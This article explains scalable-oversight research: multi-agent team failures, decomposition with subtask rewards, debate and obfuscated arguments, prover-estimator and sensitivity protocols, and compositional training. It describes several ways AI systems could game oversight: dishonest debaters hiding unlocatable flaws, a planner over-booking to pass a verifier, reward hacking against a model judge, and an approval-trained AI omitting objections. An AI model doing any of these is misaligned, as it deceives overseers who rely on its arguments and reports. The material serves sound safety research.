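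In an earlier version of their study, which covered five systems and 150 tasks, Cemri and colleagues tried giving agents clearer roles and organising them better. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that these changes were not enough on their own. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), the researchers did not expect better models to be enough either, because even capable people fail in a badly structured organisation.

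Some failures have a more mundane cause, such as a badly formatted reply. *MASLab* (2025) examined a system in which a model first recruits a team of agents. With a fairly small model, 57% of the system's failures on a mathematics test happened because a model did not reply in the required format, so the system never produced an answer. Meyerson and colleagues could discard a badly formatted reply and ask again, because each reply covered a single move.

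Communication between agents can also remove correct information. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that estimated the probability of future events. In one case, the agents criticised each other's estimates, and a correct minority view disappeared. In another, the agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. These are single cases, so they don't show how often such failures happen.

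### One agent or several?

A list of failures cannot show whether a single agent would have done better. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared the two directly. They tested up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task, giving single agents and teams the same tools and about the same total amount of computation. In some teams, a coordinator divided the work and checked the results. In others, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers together. These are average success rates, rounded to the nearest percentage point:

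| Task | One agent | Team with a coordinator | Team without communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 32% | 21% |
| Office work | 63% | 62% | 56% |
| Fixing faults in software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Command-line computing tasks | 34% | 28% | 35% |
| Making objects in Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 17% |

Kim and colleagues also tested teams whose agents debated each other, with and without a coordinator. Averaged over all the teams and tasks, the effect of using a team was almost exactly zero. This average combines a large gain in financial analysis with a large loss in Minecraft, a video game in which players build objects from raw materials.

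The financial work divided naturally, since one agent could study news about regulation, another a company's official filings and a third its operations, and a coordinator could combine what they found. In Minecraft, a single agent made a wall by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting it. A team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, although the lookup took a single step and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent did anything necessary, and the agents' messages to each other took computation that a single agent could have used for the task.

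Kim and colleagues conclude that teams suit tasks with parallel parts and do badly when each step depends on the last. Dividing the work still succeeded on the Towers of Hanoi, where each of the million moves depends on the one before, but the conditions were different. Each Hanoi worker received the complete position and didn't need to confer with the others. Meyerson and colleagues also ran at least three attempts at every move, whereas the Minecraft teams had to share roughly the budget of a single agent. The Minecraft result therefore shows that dividing a sequential task can be a bad use of a fixed budget, but not that it can't work.

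A coordinator seems to help preserve context. Agents working alone failed to use something already established, such as an earlier fact, in 16% to 25% of cases. The rate was 24% in teams without communication and 8% in teams with a coordinator. Kim and colleagues also report that teams without communication amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams with a coordinator. These figures are estimates of the extra work caused by coordination failures, but the share of tasks that failed was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as high for teams as for single agents.

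Teams also helped less when a single agent already did well. Kim and colleagues found that when a single agent's success rate was above about 45%, adding agents tended to do more harm than good. This threshold is tentative, because it rests on only six kinds of task, and the statistical evidence for it weakened when they accounted for how similar results were within each kind. The two computing tasks used only 20 problems each. The strongest models they tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also well behind those available now. If the pattern holds, better models will make teams unnecessary for some of today's tasks, and developers will keep using teams for the harder ones.

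Larger teams spend more of their effort on communication. Kim and colleagues estimate that with a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for its own reasoning once a team grows beyond three or four. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a larger efficient size for teams of agents building applications. Each agent processed the least text in teams of about eight, and beyond that, adding agents brought diminishing gains while the total amount of text kept rising. The two team sizes are based on different measures, and neither is likely to apply to every task. Agents in a team of eight may also process little text because they communicate too little, which could later result in parts that don't fit together.

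## Can every subtask pass inspection while the whole is wrong?

A single agent that sees the whole task can also put good parts together badly. Mai and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that has to book a restaurant for a group of friends. Its program has three functions, which ask a person which restaurants they like, find a restaurant that suits everybody, and book a table. The friends get one table if the agent asks everyone and then uses the other two functions in that order. If it instead books a table whenever somebody names a restaurant, before looking for one that suits everybody, eight friends who each name three restaurants will have 24 tables.

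Someone who tested the three functions separately would correctly approve all of them. The mistake is in how the program combines them, which no test of a single function covers.

### Rewarding the parts and hoping for the whole

Mai and colleagues want to train a planner, a model more capable than people, on tasks that people cannot judge. Their procedure has five steps:

1. The planner splits a hard task into subtasks.
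2. A second AI, of roughly human ability, solves each subtask and scores the solution. People have trained this AI to share their values, and they retrain it regularly in case those values change.
3. The planner combines the solutions.
4. A rule-based verifier checks whether the complete solution is correct.
5. The planner trains by reinforcement learning on the verifier's score plus the sum of the subtask scores.

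Unlike in iterated amplification, the planner decides how to combine the solutions, and nobody checks whether people would want the combination. The procedure therefore relies on the part-to-complete generalization hypothesis, which is that a model whose subtask solutions fit human values will also produce complete solutions that fit them.

In the restaurant example, suppose the verifier checks only that the friends have a table at a restaurant they all like. Both programs pass and earn the same scores for their functions. On a busy Saturday the bad program may even score higher, because it reserves tables before other customers can. Nothing in the reward favours the program that people want, so the approach depends on the planner working out what people want from the scores on the parts, as Mai and colleagues hope it will. They compare this to weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong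 model trained on a weaker model's flawed labels sometimes does better than the weaker model.

They also argue that the combination would be hard for a planner to exploit, because the planner would have to satisfy several independent constraints at once. But the bad restaurant program easily satisfies all three, since none of them concerns the number of bookings. Adding up the subtask scores may also let the planner raise its reward by creating more subtasks, if most of them earn a positive score. Cheng and colleagues' models did something similar by adding steps.

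Mai and colleagues suggest three ways to make the hypothesis more likely to hold:

- **Restrict the combinations.** Developers could allow only simple structures, such as sequences or trees. The bad program has a loop inside a loop (for each friend, for each restaurant), so a ban on nested loops would exclude it. However, a program could still collect every restaurant in one list and then book everything on the list, with no nested loop.
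- **Balance the subtasks.** If the subtasks are very simple, most of the difficult decisions end up in the combination. The planner should make each subtask about as hard as the human-level AI can judge. If "choose and book a restaurant" were one subtask, the judge would see the extra bookings.
- **Summarise the whole.** The planner could describe its complete solution in general terms for the human-level AI to judge. A judge would object to "book every restaurant anyone mentions", but the planner writes the summary and may leave that out.

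The second repair seems the most promising because it puts the risky decision where somebody will look at it, but it works only if that decision is small enough to judge. Mai and colleagues ran no experiments on any of the three repairs. To test the hypothesis, they propose Anthropic's method of checking laypeople's results against expert knowledge, with the laypeople giving feedback only on the parts.

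### Subtasks that still need judgement

People can at least judge the parts of the restaurant program. Bowkis and colleagues, writing in May 2026 at the UK's AI Security Institute, are concerned with work in which even the parts are hard to judge. They consider a plan to have AI agents do much of the research on whether the next generation of agents is safe. The final product would be an estimate of the probability that the new agent is not scheming, that is, not covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.

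One subtask might be to decide how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about the new agent. This question is far narrower than the whole task, but it has no clear right answer, and experts may disagree about it. If the judge overrates the experiment, any safety assessment that relies on it could be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues still think decomposition is useful as long as each subtask is easier to judge correctly than the whole. They leave open how often that is true of safety research.

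Scientists make such misjudgements all the time, and further research often corrects them. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until the 1887 Michelson-Morley experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity led physicists to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues point out that safety researchers may not get the chance to correct their mistakes. If their assessment is too optimistic, somebody may deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

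### Ten studies and one assumption

People can judge every piece of evidence correctly and still combine the pieces wrongly. Suppose a system is initially as likely to be safe as dangerous, and ten studies each produce a result that is twice as likely if the system is safe as if it is dangerous. If the studies are independent, the odds of safety become 2¹⁰ to 1, or 1,024 to 1. The chance of danger is then 1 ÷ 1,025, or about 0.1%.

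Now suppose that all ten studies assume that the system behaves the same way in tests as it does in use. After the results are in, there is still a 10% chance that this assumption is false. In that case the studies are uninformative, and the chance of danger is still 50%. The overall chance of danger is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5.1%

This is about fifty times the first figure, even though nobody has misread a single study. More studies of the same kind hardly help:

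| Number of studies | Chance of danger if they are independent | Chance of danger if a 10% chance remains that their shared assumption is false |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.0% | 7.7% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 5.0% |

One more study that also favoured safety two to one, but did not depend on the assumption, would reduce the chance of danger from 5.1% to 2.6%. Ten more studies that do depend on it would reduce the chance by much less. An overseer cannot detect this difference by counting approved studies.

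Bowkis and colleagues expect shared errors to be more common in research by AI agents, because copies of an agent have the same weights and training. The human reviewers may also share a bias, and the studies may share a method. Some of these connections are easy to spot, such as when two papers use the same technique. Others don't show up when reviewers compare papers two at a time. For example, if two people each toss a coin and a third records whether the coins match, any two of the results are independent, but together they determine the third.

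Three methods partly address this problem. Engineers who assess the safety of complex systems sometimes draw a network of which pieces of evidence depend on which others, but they can only draw the dependences they know about. An agent could select a few key papers, which would leave less to combine, but the overseer would have to trust its selection. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having an agent write a few new papers that capture what a large body of research found, and scoring them by how well another agent could use them to predict the original conclusions. People would have less to read, but if the original conclusions all rest on a false assumption, papers that predict them perfectly may well rest on it too.

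### A flaw that neither side can find

An argument can also fail because of one bad step among many good ones. In debate, another method of scalable oversight, an AI opponent is supposed to find that step. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI agents take turns making short statements, after which a person judges which agent gave the most true and useful information.

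Suppose a host wants to know whether a guest who avoids dairy can eat the apple tart. The first debater says yes, and the second says the pastry contains butter. The first replies that the cook used margarine, and the second points to a wrapper in the bin. The host only has to read the wrapper. In a recursive debate, the debaters narrow the dispute like this until it concerns something the judge can check. The judge sees a tiny part of the argument and trusts the debater challenging it to have chosen the part that matters.

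Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that this trust can be misplaced. When they had people debate physics questions in front of human judges, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called these "obfuscated arguments."

In a simple case, two debaters argue about whether a very large number is prime. It is the product of two primes. A quick test shows both debaters that it is not prime, but neither can find its factors. The dishonest debater claims it is prime, divides the numbers up to its square root into ten ranges, and says that none contains a factor. Nine of these ten subclaims are true. The honest debater knows one is false but not which, and has to guess. The dishonest debater then divides the chosen range into ten smaller ones, and so on. For a number of the size used in modern encryption, reaching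 the factor would take about 300 correct guesses in a row.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would work, because the honest debater could explain to the judge that finding factors is hard and testing for primes is easy. But they describe a general recipe that is less conspicuous. Suppose both debaters know that a bridge will not hold a lorry, and neither knows whether its steel came from a northern or a southern mill. The dishonest debater makes two claims:

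- The steel came from the northern mill.
- If the steel came from the northern mill, the bridge will hold.

If the steel is northern, the second claim is false. If it is southern, the first is false, and the second counts as true in formal logic because its condition is not met. The dishonest debater can defend each claim with two more of the same kind. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, exactly one of them is false, and each is 99.9% likely to be true.

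A judge who knew all of these probabilities could still get the whole wrong by treating the claims as independent. The judge would then put the chance that they are all true at (1,023 ÷ 1,024)¹⁰²⁴, or 37%, when it is zero. To deal with this, Barnes and Christiano let debaters give probabilities that depend on earlier answers. The honest debater can then say that the steel is 50% likely to be northern, and that if it is, the second claim is certainly false. This expresses the honest view correctly, but the judge still has to decide whether to believe it.

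Rejecting every long argument would not solve the problem, because honest arguments can be just as long. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments about the physics questions, some had around 30 claims and were still less than half complete. To side with the honest debater, a judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a single claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. A judge who checks a claim in an obfuscated argument will almost always find that it is true, as they always would in an honest argument.

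A model that knows the right answer may not be able to explain it in a way people can check. Experts often know things through long experience, and the only argument a layperson could follow may be much longer than the expert's own reasoning. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* likewise argues that a model's computation may be short even when the version people can check is too long for the model to write out. Barnes and Christiano think the problem may also limit iterated amplification, because someone could split a question into subquestions that the model cannot answer.

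### Letting the opponent be unsure

A code reviewer may be confident that a long, untested program contains a bug without being able to point to it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate in which an AI can express that kind of doubt without having to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, makes a claim and splits it into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true and says how the subclaims depend on one another. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process with that subclaim until they reach a final one, which a person judges.

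If the prover is right about which way the estimator's probability is off, it gains the size of the error, and if not, it loses that amount. Nobody knows the truth until the last round, so before then the protocol checks each of the estimator's probabilities against what its next set of probabilities implies.

In the example of the large number, the estimator can say that each of the ten ranges is 90% likely to have no factor, and that exactly one of them has one. It therefore gives the claim that the number is prime no chance at all. Suppose the prover picks a range, says that 90% is too low, and a person could settle the matter. The prover would be right nine times out of ten and gain 0.1 each time, but would lose 0.9 the other time:

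0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

The prover gains nothing on average, because it doesn't know where the flaw is either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an estimator with computing power comparable to the prover's can always find probabilities that leave a dishonest prover almost no reward from such challenges, averaged over many questions. Each step must have few subclaims, because the estimator's work grows exponentially with their number.

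However, a dishonest estimator can give the same answer to an honest prover. Suppose ten subclaims are all true and the conclusion depends on every one. The estimator again says that each is 90% likely and that exactly one is false. It is completely wrong about the conclusion but off by only 10 percentage points on each subclaim, so the prover has little to gain by challenging any of them. If this repeats over three levels of the argument, the error on each subclaim at the bottom is only 0.1 percentage points.

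To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the honest prover's argument to be stable. Stable means that if every subclaim's probability is wrong by at most ε, the conclusion's probability is wrong by at most ρ × ε, where ρ (rho) measures how sensitive the argument is to such errors. When the conclusion needs every subclaim, ρ equals the number of subclaims, so an argument with a hundred subclaims has a ρ of 100.

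An argument from many pieces of evidence can be much more stable. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, and the claim is that most studies support it. To overturn the claim, a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, would have to be wrong. To deny the claim, an estimator would therefore have to be off by at least 25 percentage points on some favourable study, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

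(The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that led to an error in the main theorem. Three of the authors found and corrected it, and the 2026 revision gives the definition above.)

A dishonest prover gains nothing by making an unstable argument, so stability matters for the method's usefulness but not for its safety. But the protocol still can't distinguish an honest fragile argument from an obfuscated one, so it rejects both. Barnes and Christiano had already suggested that overseers could trust arguments that would be wrong only if they contained many flaws, but doubted that many important decisions could be supported by such arguments. For mathematics, where one wrong step can ruin a proof, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest asking for proofs that a computer can check and keeping debate for less exact claims.

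### How much checking a fragile argument needs

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The first debater splits a claim into subclaims and says which are true. The second can win at once by showing that the argument is too sensitive. Otherwise, it picks a subclaim at random to pursue, with probabilities based on how much the conclusion depends on each one.

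Suppose the first debater says that 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion, and that a majority would be enough. If the conclusion is false, at least 17 of the 66 must be wrong or misdescribed, so checking one at random finds a bad paper about a quarter of the time. If only 50 papers support the conclusion, one bad paper could overturn it, and a random check would find that paper only 2% of the time. A debater who relies on only 50 papers loses for making a fragile argument.

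With d levels of subclaims, one debate catches a false claim with probability at least 1 ÷ ρᵈ. For ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64, so about 190 debates would catch it 95% of the time. Checking everything would require looking at 99³, or almost a million, of the smallest claims. The guarantee holds for every question, not only on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

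Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol of this kind can do much better. If overseers can use human judgement only by asking questions, the number of answers they need is roughly proportional to ρᵈ. When every subclaim has to be true, ρ is the number of subclaims, and ρᵈ is the size of the entire argument. Choosing carefully what to inspect then saves the overseer little work, unless the argument has further structure that the overseer can use.

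### What debate takes for granted

These theorems concern how to find a false subclaim. They assume that combining true subclaims always gives a true conclusion, and that people can easily check this. The first assumption fails in the restaurant example. All three functions work, so an opponent who could dispute only the functions would have nothing to object to. Barnes and Christiano met this problem in their experiments, when debaters made true statements that were misleading together. They added a question to each round about which answer the statements support together, so that the honest debater could also dispute the combination.

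The ten safety studies raise the same issue. Suppose the prover claims that the system is safe if most of the studies are sound. This argument is very stable, and every subclaim may be true, but the system's safety does not follow from them if the assumption behind the studies is false. The prover could add the assumption as an eleventh subclaim. Under the weights in Li and colleagues' protocol, the opponent would then go to it a third of the time. But if nobody thinks of the assumption, no debate will reach it, and if the human judges hold the same false belief, they will approve the assumption when a debate does reach it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list such systematic human errors among their unsolved problems.

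Experiments have not yet tested the theory properly. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models (one to eight billion parameters) to play prover and estimator on questions about long passages of text. Larger models supplied the correct verdicts. The training hardly changed the smallest prover, and its estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%. The larger models they trained did little better. In one debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout.

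Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models learn in practice. They may be right, but their models could not split questions sensibly, so the results are weak evidence about models that can. They say their results don't refute the theory, and they did not measure obfuscation. They also trained the estimator on the correct verdict for each subclaim, which an overseer of a really difficult task would not have.

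Other recent experiments give debate in general some support. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes training models on mathematics problems with another model as the judge. When a single model trained on the judge's scores, the scores kept rising while its accuracy soon peaked and fell. Training by debate reduced this problem. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser, but only if the judges were capable enough. Neither result shows whether debaters can deal with a flaw that nobody can locate.

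### If the model could already do the whole task

A model that was fully competent at the whole task would not produce the muddled subclaims Guan and Hou saw or book 24 tables by accident. Most of the other problems would remain. A competent booking agent knows how to reserve one table, but whether it does depends on what its training rewarded. It may also discover sooner that reserving every table early is the surest way to pass the verifier's check.

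A competent safety researcher, human or AI, would notice that ten studies share a doubtful assumption. If an AI reports this, the overseer has to decide whether the objection is serious, a judgement that people find hard. An AI rewarded in training for reports that people approve of may have learned to leave the objection out.

Obfuscated arguments do not depend on incompetence, since both debaters in Barnes and Christiano's examples know the right answer. A model could also solve a problem correctly but lose the debate because it has only a long, fragile argument for its solution. Rejecting fragile arguments protects the overseer from bad work, but in this case it would make them reject good work too.

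## Can whole-task practice be supplied when nobody can judge the whole?

A model that can't yet do the whole task seems to need practice at the whole task. Most experiments on language models suggest this, as do many on people. But a model learns from practice only if something scores its attempts, and the overseer divided the task because nobody could reliably score the whole.

The repairs Mai and colleagues proposed restrict how a planner combines subtasks but don't supply the missing score. Training on subtasks alone combines the two options that Bowkis and colleagues see when people's approval of work doesn't show that it is correct. Developers can improve the feedback, for example by splitting the task into pieces that people can judge, or they can train on something easier and rely on generalisation.

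Researchers have tried to get around this by building composed tasks with known answers, teaching subtasks in a form that is easier to combine, and training on whole tasks that are easy enough to judge.

### Composed tasks with known answers

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), which reported the data-structure experiments, recommends training on multi-step tasks that a program can check. Such tasks can be built from pieces whose answers are known.

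In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan and colleagues used 25 functions that each change a string of letters, for example by removing repeated letters. The functions had names like "func_16", so a model couldn't guess what they did. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned each function separately. The researchers then trained copies of it further, either on single functions or on nested pairs, where the output of one function is the input of the next. They tested the copies on functions that had not appeared in this second stage.

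| Second stage of training | Two nested functions | Three nested functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near zero |
| Imitating its own correct solutions to pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning on pairs also raised accuracy on four nested functions from 1% to about 15%. On problems with three functions, the model trained on single functions ignored the nesting in more than half of its responses, while the model trained on pairs never did. Most of the mistakes made by the model trained on pairs were about what a single function does.

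Yuan and colleagues then tested whether the skill of combining would carry over to Countdown, a game of reaching a target using given numbers, such as making 24 from 3, 5 and 9 (3 × 5 + 9). A model that had learned only the basic Countdown skills solved about 17% of problems with three numbers. Reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and including nested functions raised it to 35%. None of these models had done reinforcement learning on Countdown. A model that could nest string functions but hadn't learned the basic Countdown skills failed completely.

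If this held generally, it would solve much of the overseer's problem. A developer could use tasks that a program can check to teach a model to combine skills, and use human feedback to teach the separate skills of a task that nobody can judge as a whole. But accuracy fell to about 6% with four numbers, and both tasks are artificial and have exact rules. Earlier evidence was less encouraging. People who learned to coordinate the parts of Space Fortress did no better on untrained tasks, and the data-structure models improved only modestly when the same problems were retold as stories.

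Reinforcement learning may also need some successful combinations to start from. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models practised chains of three to five calculations. They improved only if their earlier training had included chains of two, which is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. A possible explanation is that reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce if no attempt succeeds. This happened in *Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), where a model practising chains of five string operations never produced a correct answer and so never earned a reward. After it briefly imitated composed solutions, only 77% of which were correct, reinforcement learning improved it steadily.

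How hard a composed task is to learn depends on its structure as well as its length. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models trained on Countdown could handle more numbers than they had seen in training, as well as unfamiliar structures. But the models learned problems that divide into balanced halves before lopsided ones, some of which they never solved reliably. A developer who varied only the number of steps could miss this weakness.

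### Joining problems that already exist

In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) built composed tasks by joining existing mathematics problems. Suppose one problem asks how many eggs are in three rows of four, and another asks for the area of a square with sides of 5. The joined problem would read, "Let X be the number of eggs in three rows of four. Y is 7 less than X. What is the area of a square with sides of Y?" The model has to find 12, then 5, then 25. The final answer is the same as the second problem's, so a program can still check it.

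Xu and colleagues wanted harder problems because a model learns nothing from a problem it gets right on every attempt. During ordinary training, a model with four billion parameters reached that point on about 75% of the 12,000 problems. The researchers joined pairs of problems to make about 199,000 new ones. The ordinary tests in the table below are four sets of competition mathematics, and the results on them compare training on 12,000 original problems with training on 12,000 joined ones.

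| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary tests, trained on original problems | Ordinary tests, trained on joined pairs | Three joined problems, trained on original problems | Three joined problems, trained on joined pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 16.6% | 18.8% | 40% | 69% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 21.6% | 46% | 74% |
| 14 billion | 25.7% | 30.4% | 70% | 80% |
| 30 billion | 15.5% | 30.1% | 58% | 78% |

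The 30-billion-parameter model's large gain on ordinary tests is partly due to its low score after ordinary training, which was below the smallest model's. The other gains are smaller but consistent.

Further experiments with the smallest model suggest that it benefited from the dependence between the problems. Its average score on six tests, including two on other subjects, was 28.1% after ordinary training and 30.3% after training on joined problems. Training on pairs of unlinked problems lowered the average to 24.8%, and training on linked problems with the first answer supplied left it at 28.0%.

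The link also means that checking the final answer nearly checks both steps. Only 0.43% of the attempts that Xu and colleagues analysed reached the right final answer with a wrong first answer. The model therefore gets some of the benefit of process supervision without anyone marking the steps.

The method doesn't extend directly to tasks that have no verifier. It needs a number in the first answer, a number to replace in the second problem, and a known final answer. The joined problem is harder to solve than either original, but no harder to judge than the second one. Tasks that call for oversight by decomposition, however, are hard to judge even for someone who has judged every part. Joined problems can help with those tasks only if the skill of combining parts transfers to them.

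### Answers built from the model's own subanswers

When nobody has an answer key, a developer can combine the model's own answers to subtasks and train the model on the result. This method resembles iterated amplification. Shin and colleagues studied when this method works. They supplied both the decomposition and the rule for combining the subanswers.

A composed answer can be wrong because a subanswer is wrong or because the rule for combining the subanswers fails. Suppose a task has three subanswers, each wrong 5% of the time, and the rule fails on 3% of tasks when all the subanswers are right. At most 3 × 5% + 3% = 18% of the composed answers are wrong. If the model is wrong 40% of the time when it answers the whole task directly, the composed answers are much better training material than its direct answers.

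Small errors in the subanswers mattered a lot when Shin and colleagues repeated the process. Their models learned to find routes through one room, then trained on routes through longer and longer chains of rooms. A model that started with 99.4% accuracy on single rooms averaged 80.9% on chains of 2 to 13 rooms, while one that started with 79.9% averaged only 19.4%.

A bad rule caused a different problem in a task that asked for the longest run of a repeated symbol. The rule cut a string in two and kept the longest run found in either half. For 01111 and 11200 it gives a run of four, but the joined string contains six 1s in a row. Segment trees avoid this mistake by recording the runs at the edges of each piece. Shin and colleagues removed the examples that the rule got wrong from training, but this left the model with no correct examples of long runs across the join. Its accuracy was close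 to zero when such a run was three symbols longer than any run in either half.

The method also worked on more realistic tasks, including questions that require looking up several facts in turn. Training on composed answers to two- and three-step questions also improved answers to four-step questions. However, only 45% of the smallest model's first composed answers were correct, and 65% of the largest model's. An overseer could use this method without a verifier for the whole, but would need to know that the subanswers are reliable and that the rule for combining them is right. For a question such as whether a body of research shows that a system is safe, finding that rule is most of the difficulty.

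People who can't give the right answer may still be able to rule out a wrong one. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes using such judgements from narrow specialists to evaluate and train AI systems. Suppose a question has four possible answers, and a specialist rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. If the model's answer is wrong, the specialist will rule it out a third of the time. So if specialists rule out 10% of the model's answers, about 30% of its answers are wrong, even though nobody knows which of the others are right. This gives a score for the whole task, but only when the possible answers can be listed, so it doesn't work for a transit plan or a research paper.

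### Teaching subtasks in a form that combines

A model that has mastered two skills may still not use both in one solution. In *OMEGA* (2025), models became good at separate mathematical skills through reinforcement learning, but almost always failed when a problem required two of them together.

Yin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought*, tried to fix this by changing the format of the training examples, each of which showed the reasoning for one skill. In some examples, they inserted random letters before the reasoning and marked these letters as an earlier stage of the solution. This taught the model to start its reasoning after other material as well as directly after a question. During the test, a program inserted a marker for the first stage, let the model write, then inserted a marker for the second.

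These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, which learned the skills together but saw no composed examples:

| Composed task | Ordinary format | Altered format |
|---|---|---|
| Find the next letter of the alphabet and multiply using a letter's numerical code | 3.6% | 96.3% |
| Join letters and find the next letter | 60.9% | 63.3% |
| Join letters and multiply using a letter's numerical code | 72.1% | 74.3% |
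| Write a sentence with one literary and one rhetorical device | 42.0% | 49.0% |

The first result is a large improvement, and the others are small ones. An older model, Llama 2, stayed below 23% on all four tasks. The altered format could also lower accuracy. When Yin and colleagues trained a separate copy of Qwen on each skill and merged the copies, the format reduced accuracy on joining letters and finding the next one from 54.8% to 19.2%.

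Yin and colleagues then added up to 500 composed questions with answers but no worked reasoning. The model attempted them and trained on its own correct solutions. On the second task in the table, this raised accuracy to 86.9% with the altered format and 82.1% with the ordinary one, so a little composed data helped much more than altering the format did. On a standard set of mathematics problems, where skills are harder to separate, the model scored 46.5% with the altered format and 44.6% with the ordinary one.

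Changing the format requires no score for the whole task, so in principle an overseer could do it for work that nobody can judge. But the program needs the number of stages in the solution, and the overseer couldn't tell whether the change had produced the jump to 96.3% or the drop to 19.2%. Yin and colleagues could tell because they had known answers for their composed tasks or, for the sentences, another model to judge them.

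### From easy wholes to hard ones

Courses for people often move from simple whole tasks to complex ones. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, explored a version of this for problems too hard for people to supervise. They reasoned that judging a solution is usually easier than producing one, so a judge trained on easy problems might still be useful on hard ones.

One study used competition mathematics problems graded from 1 to 5, counting levels 1 to 3 as easy. A process reward model trained on the easy problems then guided reinforcement learning on problems of every level, without using the answers to the hard ones. The trained model solved 34.0% of the test problems, slightly more than the 33.0% solved by an earlier model trained with answers at every level.

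Most of the improvement was on easy problems, though, where accuracy rose from 44.1% to 53.8%. On hard problems it rose from 14.9% to 16.0%, about three more problems out of 262. Another version, which practised only on easy problems, did equally well on the hard ones. There is better evidence that a judge trained on easy problems can choose among finished solutions. In programming, a model solved 3.3% of interview-level problems with one attempt, but 10.7% when a judge trained only on introductory problems chose one of 16 attempts.

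More recent tests disagree about whether training on easy problems helps with hard ones:

- In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), models trained on harder problems could also solve easy ones, but models trained on easier problems failed to generalise upwards.
- *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) measured difficulty by how models perform, and found that training only on easy problems or only on hard ones did not generalise well to other levels.
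- In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), nearly every training method improved performance on hard problems after training on easy ones, and reinforcement learning worked best. But when the same procedure appeared in a different representation, transfer was close to zero or negative.

These results may differ because "hard" means different things. In the 2026 study, a hard problem needed more steps of a familiar procedure, such as a plan with five steps instead of three. The nested functions and joined problems were harder in the same way, and training on short versions helped with longer ones there too. A problem can also be hard because it needs an idea that easier problems don't require, and practising the easier ones would then leave out what matters most.

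Of the three approaches, this one extends most naturally to work without a verifier, because people only have to judge easy whole tasks. They could score plans for a village bus service, for example, and hope that the model learns to plan a city's transit system. But a new underground line changes where people choose to live, an effect that a village bus service mostly lacks. The easy tasks may be easy to judge because they lack such effects, and the overseer would have to predict how the model handles tasks that have them.

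### Testing transfer while experts can still judge

Developers have little practical experience to base such a prediction on. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. But developers can measure transfer on tasks that experts can still judge.

This is the idea behind sandwiching, the experimental method Anthropic used in the study of laypeople and an unreliable assistant. The method is named for the model's position between people who know less about a task than it does and people who know more. *Confirmation bias* (2025) credits the proposal to Ajeya Cotra in 2021, with an earlier version by Irving and Askell in 2019. After the experts score the non-experts' results, researchers can revise the oversight method and try again.

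In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), a non-expert guides a model writing a requirements document for a software product. An expert then scores how well the document matches what the non-expert wanted. The method is judged by how close this score comes to the one achieved under expert supervision.

The same kind of task could test whether training on subtasks transfers to the whole. One subtask might be to choose a product's features, another to decide what data it stores, and a third to plan the work. These subtasks depend on one another. For example, letting people use the product offline changes how it stores data, which changes how long it takes to build. The model should initially be bad enough at writing complete documents that it has room to improve.

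Researchers would train identical copies of the model in different ways and ask each to write complete documents for new products. Experts would score these without knowing which copy wrote them. The scores below are invented to show how to read the results:

| What the copy practises | Who scores the practice | Expert score for new documents, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | Nobody | 30 |
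| Complete documents | Non-experts | 36 |
| Subtasks | Non-experts | 42 |
| Subtasks | Experts | 48 |
| Complete documents | Experts | 60 |

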